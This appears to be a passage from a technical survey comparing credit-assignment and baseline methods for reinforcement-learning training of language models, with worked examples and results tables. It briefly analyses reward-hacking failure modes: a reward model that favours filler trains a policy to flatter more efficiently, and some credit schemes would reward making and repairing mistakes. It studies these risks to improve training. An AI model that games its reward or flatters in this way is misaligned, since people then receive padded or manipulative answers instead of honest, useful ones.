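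|---|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Best of 4 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Best of 32 | 0.999 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Best of 128 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

The right K for best-of-K sampling depends on the policy. If two steps lead to success 70% and 50% of the time, taking the best of 4 continuations shrinks the difference between their success rates from 20 percentage points to about 5.

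Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much one update improves an idealised policy. The bound rises with the variance of the prover's advantages across the steps the policy might write. It falls if the prover and the policy rank those steps in opposite orders. A prover must therefore give the steps different advantages and rank them in roughly the same order as the policy does.

The first test used an artificial task. The policy, a small neural network, writes ten tokens from a vocabulary of 15 and earns a reward of 1 if they contain a hidden five-token sequence. The prover follows a fixed rule that favours the correct next token when the latest tokens match the start of the hidden sequence, and a parameter γ sets how strongly. The policy started at about the level of a prover with γ = 5. With a γ = 10 prover it reached 100% success in 350 updates, while training on the final reward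 alone was ineffective. Only provers with γ between 8 and 15 helped. Weaker ones couldn't complete the sequence even when the policy had written part of it, and stronger ones completed it from almost any prefix, so in both cases the advantages were close to zero.

They trained a verifier to predict the prover's advantages on mathematics problems. Adding its predictions to the outcome reward made 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma models more than 7 points more accurate than the outcome reward alone did, and training needed about a sixth as many samples. The best prover for both was the 2-billion-parameter model from before reinforcement learning, although both policies overtook it within a few updates. When they used the scores to guide a search at test time, best of 4 was a better prover for the smallest model than best of 2 or best of 32. A 27-billion-parameter model did better with the 9-billion-parameter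 model as its prover than with itself.

Rewarding a strong prover's success rate, instead of the change in that rate, failed badly. The policies learned only to rephrase the question, because a strong prover is still likely to succeed after any number of rephrasings.

Setlur and colleagues also argue that using the policy as its own prover, as Kazemnejad and colleagues do in VinePPO, gains little. Their argument is right about the expected update but leaves out noise. VinePPO's gains came from estimating the same quantity more accurately, so the two methods help in different ways. In the later resampling methods described above, the current policy or a frozen copy of it writes the endings, so they don't test whether a different prover would have done better. Setlur and colleagues kept their prover fixed during training and leave open how to choose one automatically as the policy improves.

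### Removing luck with later information

In *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020) describe Alice, who plays poorly in a football match but wins because of a strong teammate she has never met. Ordinary training reinforces everything Alice did, because its baseline is the result expected with an average teammate. Once we know how good the teammate was, we can see that the win was likely and that Alice's play deserves little credit for it.

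Their method therefore subtracts V(h, Φ), the average reward given both the prefix and some later information Φ. It requires that Φ say nothing about which action the policy took:

P(a | h, Φ) = π(a | h)

Under this condition the expected update is unchanged, and the mean squared credit is no higher than with the ordinary continuation value.

Suppose a language model sends a query to a search tool that is down 20% of the time, whatever the query. The model is equally likely to write a good query or a poor one. When the tool works, a good query leads to a correct answer 90% of the time and a poor one 50% of the time. When the tool is down, the model always fails. The continuation value is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. A baseline that can take the tool's state into account is 0.70 when the tool works and 0 when it is down.

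| Tool | Query | Average reward | Credit against 0.56 | Credit given the state of the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Good | 0.90 | +0.34 | +0.20 |
| Working | Poor | 0.50 | −0.06 | −0.20 |
| Down | Good | 0 | −0.56 | 0 |
| Down | Poor | 0 | −0.56 | 0 |

With either baseline, the good query gets +0.16 on average and the poor one gets −0.16. But the second baseline no longer penalises good queries for outages, and the mean squared credit falls from about 0.25 to 0.17.

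The method fails if Φ reveals the action. Suppose the tool always works and the answer is right exactly when the search finds a certain passage. Whether the search finds it is also later information, but a good query makes finding it more likely. If Φ includes this information, the average reward is 1 when the search finds the passage and 0 when it doesn't. The baseline then always equals the reward, as in the two-action case from Meng and colleagues, and the policy learns nothing. Mesnard and colleagues call this a form of "learned helplessness", because the agent attributes to chance what its own action caused.

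They also correct the baseline by multiplying it by π(a | h) / P(a | h, Φ). Among searches that find the passage, 64.3% used the good query, so its baseline becomes 0.5/0.643 = 0.78 and its credit 0.22. The poor query's baseline becomes 1.4 and its credit −0.40. The good query finds the passage 90% of the time and the poor query 50%, so their average credits are +0.20 and −0.20, the correct advantages. The correction fails if Φ rules out an action that the policy might have taken, and dividing by small probabilities adds noise.

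In practice, Mesnard and colleagues train one neural network to extract Φ from the whole episode and a second to predict the action from Φ. Training penalises the first network whenever Φ makes the action easier to predict. On a simple task with a noisy reward, more noise severely hurt ordinary training but barely affected this method. But with almost no noise, the method did somewhat worse than ordinary training because some information about the action still leaked into Φ. Weakening the penalty made its results much worse.

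They also tested an environment in which an agent can pick up a key and then collects apples whose value varies randomly between episodes. At the end, it earns a small reward if it opens a door with the key. An ordinary method needed about three billion steps to open the door 80% of the time, because the apples dominated the total reward. The new method quickly and consistently learned to open the door.

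### What counts as chance in text

When one model writes a text by itself and a program checks the answer, the only randomness after a given action is the sampling of later tokens. Mesnard and colleagues treat this sampling as chance relative to the earlier action. But later text is a poor source for Φ because it usually depends on that action.

Tools, users and other models add randomness from outside the policy. For example, a web page may fail to load, or a user may be unusually easy to satisfy. A trainer can include such facts in the baseline if the policy's text did not influence them. The baseline can therefore include a user's patience before the conversation, but not the user's mood after an insulting reply.

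When other models continue the text, a trainer can also avoid the leak by running them separately. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) trains a "Thinker" that helps a second model solve problems. The Thinker's credit is the score of their joint run minus the score of a run in which the solver works alone. The solo run is independent of what the Thinker wrote, so the baseline does not bias the Thinker's update. But chance can affect the two runs differently, so if the solver makes a random mistake only in the joint run, the Thinker still loses credit.

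### Would the reward have come anyway?

Hindsight can also show whether an action contributed to a particular reward at all. In COCOA, the method of Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023), in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, an action's contribution to a later outcome u is

w = P(a | h, u) / π(a | h) − 1

Suppose an agent picks up a key half the time and needs it to reach a treasure. It picked up the key in every run that reaches the treasure, so the key's contribution to that reward is 1/0.5 − 1 = +1. The key doesn't affect whether the agent collects apples, so the agent picked it up in half the runs where it gets an apple, and the contribution is 0.5/0.5 − 1 = 0. COCOA multiplies each reward by the contribution, so random variation in the apples no longer affects the credit for the key.

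The result depends on how the outcome u is defined. If u is the complete later state, and that state reveals all earlier actions, then P(a | h, u) is 1 for every action the agent took, useful or not. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the method then reduces to REINFORCE and is just as noisy. A finished response always contains every step that led to it, so when the method is applied to text, u has to be the reward or something close to it.

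When the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer, a step's contribution equals its advantage divided by the continuation value. For step B from the earlier example, this is −0.06/0.76, or about −0.08. Averaging this over right and wrong responses gives the ordinary advantage again. COCOA is more useful for an agent that earns several rewards in one run, because there it can separate a step's contribution to one reward from its contribution to another.

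Meulemans and colleagues tested the method on a version of the key task with 100 steps between the key and the door. With exact contributions, the agent solved the task almost immediately. With learned contributions, it still needed fewer episodes than the other methods. When some apples were worth exactly as much as the treasure, a version that identified outcomes by their reward value did worse, while one that used learned features of the outcome still did well. The same problem could arise in text if correct formatting and a correct answer each earned one point. The tasks had only a few actions, and estimating P(a | h, u) for whole sentences would be much harder.

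In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) replace some of the actions in a run with draws from a baseline policy. To keep the actual run's luck in the comparison, they reuse the recorded chance event wherever the new run has the same state and action, and draw a new one elsewhere. An action's credit is its Shapley value over all the sets of actions they could replace. The baseline policy can be random, a fixed earlier policy or the current policy, which they use in training.

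*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* mainly tests its method on a 100-step task. The first action leads either to a branch where the last action decides the reward or to one where a coin toss does. On the coin-toss branch, the last action should get no credit even if the agent wins. When the rewards had no added noise, several older methods did as well as the new one or better. With noise of standard deviation 3, the new method succeeded more often than all of them, over 50 runs per method, because the shared noise cancels in the comparison. Li and colleagues expect little gain in learning speed where the environment is deterministic, as it is for text without tools or other speakers.

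The rule for reusing chance also works less well for text. Suppose the opening sentence of a response makes no difference and the second sentence decides whether the answer is right. The policy gets the second sentence right half the time. In a right response, the second sentence should get +0.5 and the opening 0. But replacing the opening changes the prefix, so the method also draws a new second sentence. If the policy never writes the same opening twice, each sentence gets +0.25 in a right response and −0.25 in a wrong one. The opening's credit averages to zero but adds noise, and the second sentence gets only half its advantage.

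Li and colleagues state that dividing the reward this way doesn't change the expected update. In this example, that holds only if each sentence receives the sum of both shares. Their own test avoids the problem because its states don't record the actions that made no difference.

### Rescoring the same text with different information

COCOA's formula suggests a way to obtain credit from a language model. One can tell the model how the text turned out, have it process the same text again, and see which tokens become more likely. This takes only an extra pass or two because the model generates no new text. If the model revised its probabilities exactly by Bayes' rule, the steps in the earlier example would change as follows.

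| Step | Usual probability | Told that the answer is right | Told that the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.375 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.375 |

A step with a positive advantage becomes more likely in one case and less likely in the other, and the reverse is true for a step with a negative advantage.

*Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (He, Wu and Wang, 2026) tested whether real models behave this way. It rescored 400 solutions by Qwen3 models to 100 mathematics problems under two opposite prompts. One prompt said that a verifier had found the answer correct and lavishly praised the reasoning, while the other called the answer incorrect and the reasoning terrible. More than 80% of tokens barely changed in probability under either prompt. Of those that changed noticeably under both, 91% to 96% moved in the same direction. Across the whole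 vocabulary, about 58% of the total change in probabilities was common to the two prompts. Three other pairs of prompts, including one with a correct and an incorrect reference solution, led to the same conclusions.

The largest changes were in words such as "Wait", "Therefore" and "But", while digits and mathematical symbols hardly changed. This is probably because any verdict placed before a solution changes the style the model predicts. If so, comparing each prompt with no prompt mostly measures this shared effect, much as replacing a word with padding partly measures the model's response to padding.

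He and colleagues therefore use only the size of the change, not its direction, and treat a larger change as a sign that a token deserves slightly less credit. Their method, CSCR, takes the larger of a token's two changes in log probability. The token keeps a weight of 1 if that change is below 0.05, and the weight falls gradually towards 0.8 as the change grows beyond that. The method then rescales the weights to average 1 within each response and multiplies them by the usual GRPO advantage, so whether a token becomes more or less likely still depends on the verifier's result. The table gives accuracy averaged over five sets of competition problems.

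| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 69.6% |
| Imitating the model that has seen the answer (OPSD) | 46.7% | 68.7% |
| GRPO | 49.0% | 71.2% |
| Contrasting right and wrong responses (RLCSD) | 49.5% | 71.5% |
| CSCR | 53.7% | 73.3% |

OPSD trains the policy to match the probabilities it assigns when the prompt includes the correct answer, and this made both models slightly worse. RLCSD contrasts right and wrong responses to isolate the relevant part of the change in probabilities, and it did a little better than GRPO.

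Two further tests support the diagnosis more clearly than they support the remedy. In the first, He and colleagues let the direction of the change override the verifier for the most affected tokens. Even when this reversed the sign of the credit for only about 1.5% of tokens, training collapsed within about 30 updates, and the model repeated words like "the" and "but" until it reached the length limit. In the second, they raised the credit of sensitive tokens instead of lowering it. A small increase also beat GRPO, but by less than a small decrease. Some of CSCR's gain may therefore come simply from weighting tokens unevenly. Lowering the weights further, towards 0.5 or 0, made training collapse.

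*CoRT* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) applies rescoring to tasks that a judge grades against a rubric, a list of explicit criteria. The policy processes its response under two matching prompts, one with the criteria and one without. The method treats the difference in each token's log probability as a measure of how much the token depends on the criteria. It converts these differences into bounded weights and uses them to redistribute the GRPO advantage among the tokens. Across several models and instruction-following benchmarks, *CoRT* scored an average of 4.4 percentage points higher than GRPO with the same response-level rewards.

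CoRT treats sensitivity as a sign of relevance, whereas CSCR treats it as a reason to reduce credit. Both can work because they add different information. A criterion such as "states the maximum dose" describes the content of a good answer, which a verdict does not, so the tokens that give the dose should react to it. But rubrics can also affect tokens that carry little content. In *CriPO* (2026), which uses a similar comparison on medical questions, the tokens that stood out included formatting, connecting words and grammatical function words as well as facts and numbers. *Using Experience Twice* (2026) adds the difference between the two passes to the advantage instead of using it as a weight. This can in principle reverse the sign of a token's credit, which is what went wrong when He and colleagues trusted the direction of the change.

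Showing the model a reference answer instead of criteria introduces another bias by penalising good responses that use different words. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) measured how a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored several valid answers to the same science questions. Replacing a rubric in the prompt with the reference answer raised the likelihood of that answer's tokens, relative to those of other valid answers, by a factor of about 2.3 on average. With the rubric, the model scored the reference answer and the others almost equally.

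For agents, the added information can be the final state of the task. *RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) scores each action with and without the final observation in the prompt. It weights the final reward by the ratio of the two scores, relative to the other actions in the run, and then compares actions taken from the same observed state. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way completed 96.4% of household tasks in the simulated environment ALFWorld. GiGPO, which makes the same comparison without these weights, reached 90.9%, although that score comes from an earlier paper.

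Chakrabarti and Indurthi describe these weights as relevance, not causal contribution. The final state may reveal what the agent did, and in that case COCOA stops working. If the last observation shows that the system accepted option C, the action "choose C" looks much more plausible in hindsight, even if the agent guessed. Zhang raises the same objection to HCAPO, an earlier method of this kind, because knowing the outcome does not by itself separate luck from contribution.

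## Which reference fits what the reward should teach

Which reference to use depends on what the credit is for. A trainer who wants to improve the current policy needs to know which pieces of text did better than what the policy would otherwise have written. Someone who wants to keep behaviour that is already good needs to know whether further training will erode it. An auditor explaining a response needs to know what the result depended on, even if the policy would never have written anything else.

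### Five cases

The following cases show how far the references can disagree.

- **A necessary step.** The policy converts miles to kilometres 99% of the time and then succeeds 90% of the time. It succeeds 20% of the time after any other step, and 10% of the time if the step is blank.
- **Two sentences that each suffice.** A response earns 1 point for giving a shop's closing time. The first sentence gives it and the last repeats it. The policy gives the time in its first sentence 60% of the time, and when it doesn't, it mentions the time later in half of cases.
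- **Polite filler.** A reward model gives 5.2 to a response that opens with "Great question!", 5.3 to one that starts with the answer, and 4.9 to one with a blank in place of the opening. The policy writes the filler 70% of the time and starts with the answer otherwise.
- **A repaired mistake.** The policy makes an arithmetic mistake 20% of the time. Its chance of success is then 30%, compared with 95% after correct arithmetic. It repairs the mistake in a quarter of cases, after which it succeeds 90% of the time. If it carries on without a repair, it succeeds 10% of the time.
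- **A habitual warning.** An answer about cleaning products scores 1 if it warns against mixing bleach and ammonia, and 0.4 if it doesn't. Training has raised the share of answers with the warning from 30% to 99.9%.

In the table, the empty reference is the same text with one piece blanked out, and the typical response is what the policy is most likely to write at that point. The figures are calculated as if the average scores were known.

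| Piece | Empty | Typical response | One sample | Expected continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary step | +0.80 | 0 | 0 or +0.70 | +0.007 |
| First sufficient sentence | 0 | 0 | 0 or +0.50 | +0.20 |
| Second sufficient sentence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Polite filler | +0.30 | 0 | 0 or −0.10 | −0.03 |
| Mistake | 0 | −0.65 | 0 or −0.65 | −0.52 |
| Repair | +0.80 | +0.80 | 0 or +0.80 | +0.60 |
| Habitual warning | +0.60 | 0 | 0 or +0.60 | +0.0006 |

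The last column is the one to use for improving the policy. The policy would gain almost nothing by writing the conversion or the warning more often, because it rarely leaves them out. The mistake and the repair together get +0.08, because the chance of success rises from 0.82 before the mistake to 0.90 after the repair.

Blanking gives the mistake no penalty, since the repair still supplies the right number, and gives the repair +0.80. If a trainer added these credits to the reward, a policy could get more reward by making mistakes and fixing them, as with the muddled solution discussed earlier. Blanking also gives the filler +0.30, although a direct opening would have scored higher. That credit may mostly reflect a penalty for the gap that blanking leaves in the text.

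An auditor would prefer the first column for the conversion and the warning, because the score depends heavily on both. The same column is misleading for the two sufficient sentences, because deleting both would lose the whole point.

### Keeping a habit

Using the model from before training as the reference would raise the warning's credit from +0.0006 to +0.42, since that model's average score was 0.58. This would not protect the warning any better on average, because both references depend only on the prefix and so give the same expected update. If the warning has probability p, the expected push on its logit is 0.6 × p(1 − p) with either reference. This is 0.0006 when p is 99.9%, 0.054 at 90% and 0.15 at 50%.

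Suppose updates on other prompts, perhaps ones that reward short answers, push the same logit down by 0.01 each time. The upward push balances this when the policy gives the warning about 98.3% of the time, so the warning becomes slightly less frequent and then stays at that rate. If the downward push were larger than 0.15, the upward push could not balance it and the warning would disappear.

A larger credit would not help, because a group in which every answer includes the warning gives no update. *Cord* (2026), which proposes a decoding method for language models that can fill in words in any order, shows that removing the reference would only add random noise.

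The more serious problem is that training rarely includes answers without the warning. When the model gives the warning 99.9% of the time, only 0.8% of groups of eight answers contain one that omits it. *LatentHarness* (2026) avoids this problem for a model that chooses among a few internal actions, such as thinking further or recalling earlier text. It tries every action instead of waiting for the policy to sample it, so the credit doesn't fade as the policy settles on one. A trainer could do something similar with text by generating some answers without the warning, as long as the update corrects for how they were generated. A penalty for moving away from a frozen model, or a regular test for the warning, would protect the habit of including it more directly than any choice of reference.

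### Sentences that say the same thing

Redundancy like that of the two sufficient sentences is common in practice. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* cut steps from the end of correct solutions and made the model answer immediately. On average, 61% to 93% of the steps could be removed without changing the answer, depending on the model and dataset. Documents can also contain the same fact several times. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) estimated the credit of text blocks by randomly removing some of them. The copies of a fact together received about as much credit as a single block did when the fact appeared only once.

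One way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, which gives each of the two sentences 0.5 because each earns the point when it is added first and nothing when it is added second. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues for this kind of symmetry. If a team of models contains a clone of every member, removing any one member changes nothing, so a deletion test gives them all zero.

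*Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) makes a similar argument about training a model to find varied solutions. It assigns m responses that follow the same line of reasoning a joint value of log(1 + mz), where z measures the strength of that line. The Shapley value gives each response log(1 + mz)/m. Deletion gives each response only the drop in joint value when it is removed, log(1 + mz) − log(1 + (m − 1)z). With four responses and z = 1, each response gets 0.40 under Shapley and 0.22 under deletion, so the four deletion credits add up to just over half of the joint value.

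In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern define a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other things that would have to change before the result depended on it. When two sentences are each sufficient for the result, each gets 1/2, because only the other one has to be removed before the result depends on it. In the voting example of *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), each voter on the winning side has a responsibility of 1 for a 6–5 victory and 1/6 for an 11–0 victory, because in the 11–0 case five others would have to switch before one vote decided the result. Each voter's Shapley value for the 11–0 vote would be 1/11, since Shapley values, unlike degrees of responsibility, have to add up to the total.

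Other researchers think redundant copies should get little or no credit. The method in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) credits a piece of context only for what the remaining context cannot supply. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) points out that two identical models each get a Shapley value of 1/2, which does not show that either is replaceable.

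Both sides have a point, because an editor needs to know that either sentence can be cut, but not both. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) defines necessity and sufficiency separately for reasoning steps. Each closing-time sentence is sufficient but not necessary. An audit is clearer if it reports a number for each property than if it reports only 0, 1/2 or 1.

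For training, the expected continuation assigns credit according to the order in which the sentences are written. The first sentence gets +0.20 because the policy might otherwise have failed to give the time, and the second gets nothing because the first has already given it.

### The case for each reference

The expected continuation gives the correct gradient for the stated reward, and no other reference is a better default for training. However, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge, comparing against it reveals little about necessity.

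The guarantee also assumes that the policy in training wrote the text. But a batch often comes from a slightly older copy of the policy, or from separate software that computes slightly different probabilities. Trainers correct for this by multiplying each update by the ratio of the new probability to the old one, and they often clip the ratio to a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) shows that a reference may no longer cancel out after clipping.

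Suppose the older copy wrote option A 80% of the time and option B 20%, while the current policy writes them 60% and 40% of the time. The ratios are 0.75 and 2, which clipping changes to 0.8 and 1.2. Subtracting a reference b should not change the expected push on B's logit, but with these clipped ratios it adds 0.112b. With b = 0.5, B gains 0.056 regardless of its reward. Subtracting the group average keeps the zero point of the reward scale from affecting the update, because adding a constant to every reward raises the average by the same amount. That is enough when one ratio covers the whole response. With a separate clipped ratio for each token, however, Han and Hu find that the group average generally biases the update unless the trainer also subtracts the gradient term's mean from it.

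An empty reference can reveal that a result depends on something the policy always writes, and it often needs no new text. However, it compares the response with a text nobody would write. Chen and colleagues tested this kind of reference in a chain of three models that solve mathematics problems. At 150 points, they compared the results after the first model's real messages with the results after an empty one. They looked separately at 52 points where the message strongly influenced the answer and the sampled messages differed in value. At these points, deletion lowered the success rate by only 0.02 on average, but the mean absolute difference was 0.20, because an empty message often raised the success rate and, when it lowered it, did so by widely varying amounts. Some of that variation is sampling noise, since an average over 16 runs can have a typical error of up to 0.125. Replacing the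 empty message with a fixed placeholder made no detectable difference.

Letting the model continue writing after a deletion avoids the strange text, but the deleted idea can return, so Macar and colleagues kept resampling until it no longer appeared.

Comparison with a typical response is close to how people praise and blame each other. We tend to judge a doctor by what a competent doctor would have done rather than by what would have happened with no doctor. The comparison also gives a number that is easy to explain, such as "0.65 worse than the usual step". But the result depends on whose behaviour counts as typical. The bleach warning gets 0 against the current policy's most likely answer and +0.60 against the most likely answer before training. Against a careful pharmacist's answer, it would get 0 again. Under Halpern's measure, a person's responsibility can similarly change with the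 alternatives that the causal model allows.

Ordinary blame also depends on what someone could have known. Chockler and Halpern define blame as the expected degree of responsibility, given what the person knew. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) illustrates this with ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet, though none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others 0, but each has a blame of 1/10. Averaging over many endings similarly judges a language model's step by its expected result. Comparing one finished response with one greedy response can instead give a sound step a bad score because of a mistake the model happened to make later.

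A single sample equals the expected continuation on average and needs only one extra run, but it is very noisy. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) introduces TWICE, a method that removes much of this noise. It draws a new alternative for one turn, then reuses the original run's random numbers for all later turns. These numbers determine which tokens are chosen. The model adds a random number to each token's logit and picks the token with the largest total, which gives every token its proper probability if the random numbers have the right distribution.

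Suppose a model succeeds 55% of the time after its actual search query and 45% after the alternative. If the randomness in the two runs is independent, their outcomes differ about half the time, and only the run with the alternative query succeeds in 20% of comparisons. If the runs shared their randomness perfectly, only the run with the actual query would succeed in 10% of comparisons, and the rest would be ties. The average credit is 0.10 in both cases. Real runs share their randomness only partly, because different search results lead to different text. In the experiments, sharing it lowered the variance of the credit by 57%.

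The method needs tools that give the same result when called again, such as searches of a fixed collection. Live web pages would weaken the effect without biasing the credit.

### A reward that scores the wrong thing

Whichever reference is used, credit is the difference between two scores from the same reward. If the reward model in the filler example gave a direct opening 5.0 instead of 5.3, the filler's credit against the expected continuation would be +0.06. A single sample would give 0 or +0.20, a typical response 0, and a blank still +0.30. None of these references would discourage the filler, because the reward model would score it higher than a direct opening, and using the expected continuation would only train the policy to flatter more efficiently.

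If a designer dislikes the repeated closing time, the remedy is to change the reward. Subtracting 0.05 points per sentence gives the second sentence a credit of −0.05 compared with stopping. Surio and colleagues tried a similar reward, which scored the answer and subtracted 0.05 for each search. Their method then made 1.92 searches per question instead of 2.41, because alternatives that answered earlier showed which searches were unnecessary.

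### Three references at once

When a model revises its answer over several turns and a verifier scores each attempt, no one comparison covers everything a trainer may want to reward. Liao, Chen and Tang (2026), in *TCPO*, therefore combine three. Let r be a turn's score and m the best score of any earlier turn. The first credit is

α₊ max(r − m, 0) + α₀ [a solved answer stayed solved] − α₋ [a solved answer got worse] (m − r)

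where each square bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. This gives nothing to a turn that fails to improve on the best score before the problem is solved. Such a turn may still have prepared a later success, so it gets a hindsight credit instead:

u − ū

Here u is the best score that the response reaches afterwards, and ū is the average of the same quantity for other responses to the prompt that also failed to improve at that turn. For up to five of these turns per mathematics problem, the method then goes back to the same history, samples eight alternatives and scores them at once:

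q₀ − (q₁ + … + q₈)/8

where q₀ is the score of the actual turn. It chooses the turns with the least predictable text. The result replaces the hindsight credit unless all nine scores are equal.

In the next table, a model revises a program five times. The score is the share of tests the program passes, all weights are 1, and ū is 0.7.

| Turn | Score | Change from previous turn | Against best earlier turn | Hindsight |
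|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | – |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | +0.3 | 0 | +0.3 |
| 4 | 1.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | – |
| 5 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 | – |

Turn 3 only undoes the damage from turn 2. It gets +0.3 when compared with the previous turn, but nothing when compared with the best earlier turn. The third reference can also correct credit given in hindsight. For example, turn 2 broke the program but gets +0.3 because turn 4 later fixed it. If eight alternatives to turn 2 scored 0.5 on average, its credit would become −0.3.

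The term for keeping a solved answer solved is unusual because it rewards preservation directly. But it applies within one response and does not prevent the model from losing a habit during training.

Liao and colleagues tested the parts on MATH-500 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason. They counted a problem as solved if any of eight responses reached the right answer at any turn.

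| Credit | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One result shared by all turns | 56.6% |
| Each turn's own score | 59.0% |
| Change from the previous turn | 59.8% |
| Comparison with the best earlier turn | 62.2% |
| With hindsight added | 63.4% |
| With same-history alternatives added | 65.2% |

Most of the 8.6-point gain comes from the first four rows, which need no extra text. The steps are small for a set of 500 problems; the 1.2 points from hindsight are only six problems. Choosing turns at random for the third comparison gave 63.4%, no better than leaving it out, while applying it to every eligible turn gave 66.8%. Also training on the sampled alternatives gave 69.2%, so they helped more as training examples than as a reference.

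TCPO still cannot always separate a useful failed attempt from a useless one that a later turn rescued. With a right-or-wrong verifier, the actual turn and all its alternatives may fail, and the credit then depends only on hindsight. If one alternative succeeds where the actual turn failed, the actual turn gets negative credit, even if it contained half of the eventual solution. Which reference applies to a turn also depends on that turn's score, so the proof that a prefix-only reference cancels out does not cover the combination.

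### Experiments that change only the reference

Few experiments change only the reference. The TCPO table has one such step, where replacing each turn's score with its change from the previous turn added 0.8 points. The next row changes the reference too, but it also stops penalising losses before the problem is solved and adds the reward for keeping a solution.

*FlashREINFORCE* (2026) reports a much larger effect. It trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to use tools on mathematics problems, with the batch's average reward as the reference. The model averaged 36.2% accuracy and 3.3 tool calls per response. Without the negative credits, which is equivalent to using zero as the reference apart from the step size, accuracy was 9.8% and the model stopped calling tools. In theory, moving the reference to zero changes only the noise. The result fits Chung and colleagues' finding that low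 references let a policy settle too early. Another possible cause is that the method trains on text from slightly older copies of the policy, for which the theory may not hold exactly.

Surio and colleagues compared shared and independent luck with the same budget on a 3-billion-parameter model that answers questions by searching. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 42.7% with shared luck and 41.2% with independent luck. Among turns whose true advantage was at least 0.05 in size, 6.9% of credits had the wrong sign with shared luck and 20.4% with independent luck. The average credit is the same in both versions, so the comparison isolates the effect of noise in the reference. The two other comparisons of this kind, both described earlier, are Meng and colleagues' test of an action-dependent reference, which lowered the score by 1.5 points, and Wu and colleagues' test of four null tokens,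 which gave results from 50.3% to 53.8%.

An older experiment outside language comes closest to comparing the main references directly. In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, Tumer and Wolpert gave 100 simple learning programs control of one faulty measuring device each. Each program decided whether to include its device, and together they had to make the errors cancel out. All used the same learning rule. Depending on the version, each program's reward was the shared result, the shared result minus what it would have been under a fixed default action, or the shared result minus its average over the program's possible actions. Over 1,000 runs, programs that received the plain shared result struggled to learn, and those with the average as their reference did best. Only the programs that used the average made good use of additional devices.

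The fixed default corresponds to the empty reference. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* set it to zero for simplicity but noted that another choice might be easier to learn from. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) reports that the default can affect performance but, within wide ranges, does not change whether the method beats a shared reward. This is more reassuring than the results for null tokens. A program that routes data or switches devices on and off still receives an ordinary situation after a default action, but a reward model may never have seen text with parts blanked out. None of these experiments compares the four main references by training the same language model on the same reward.
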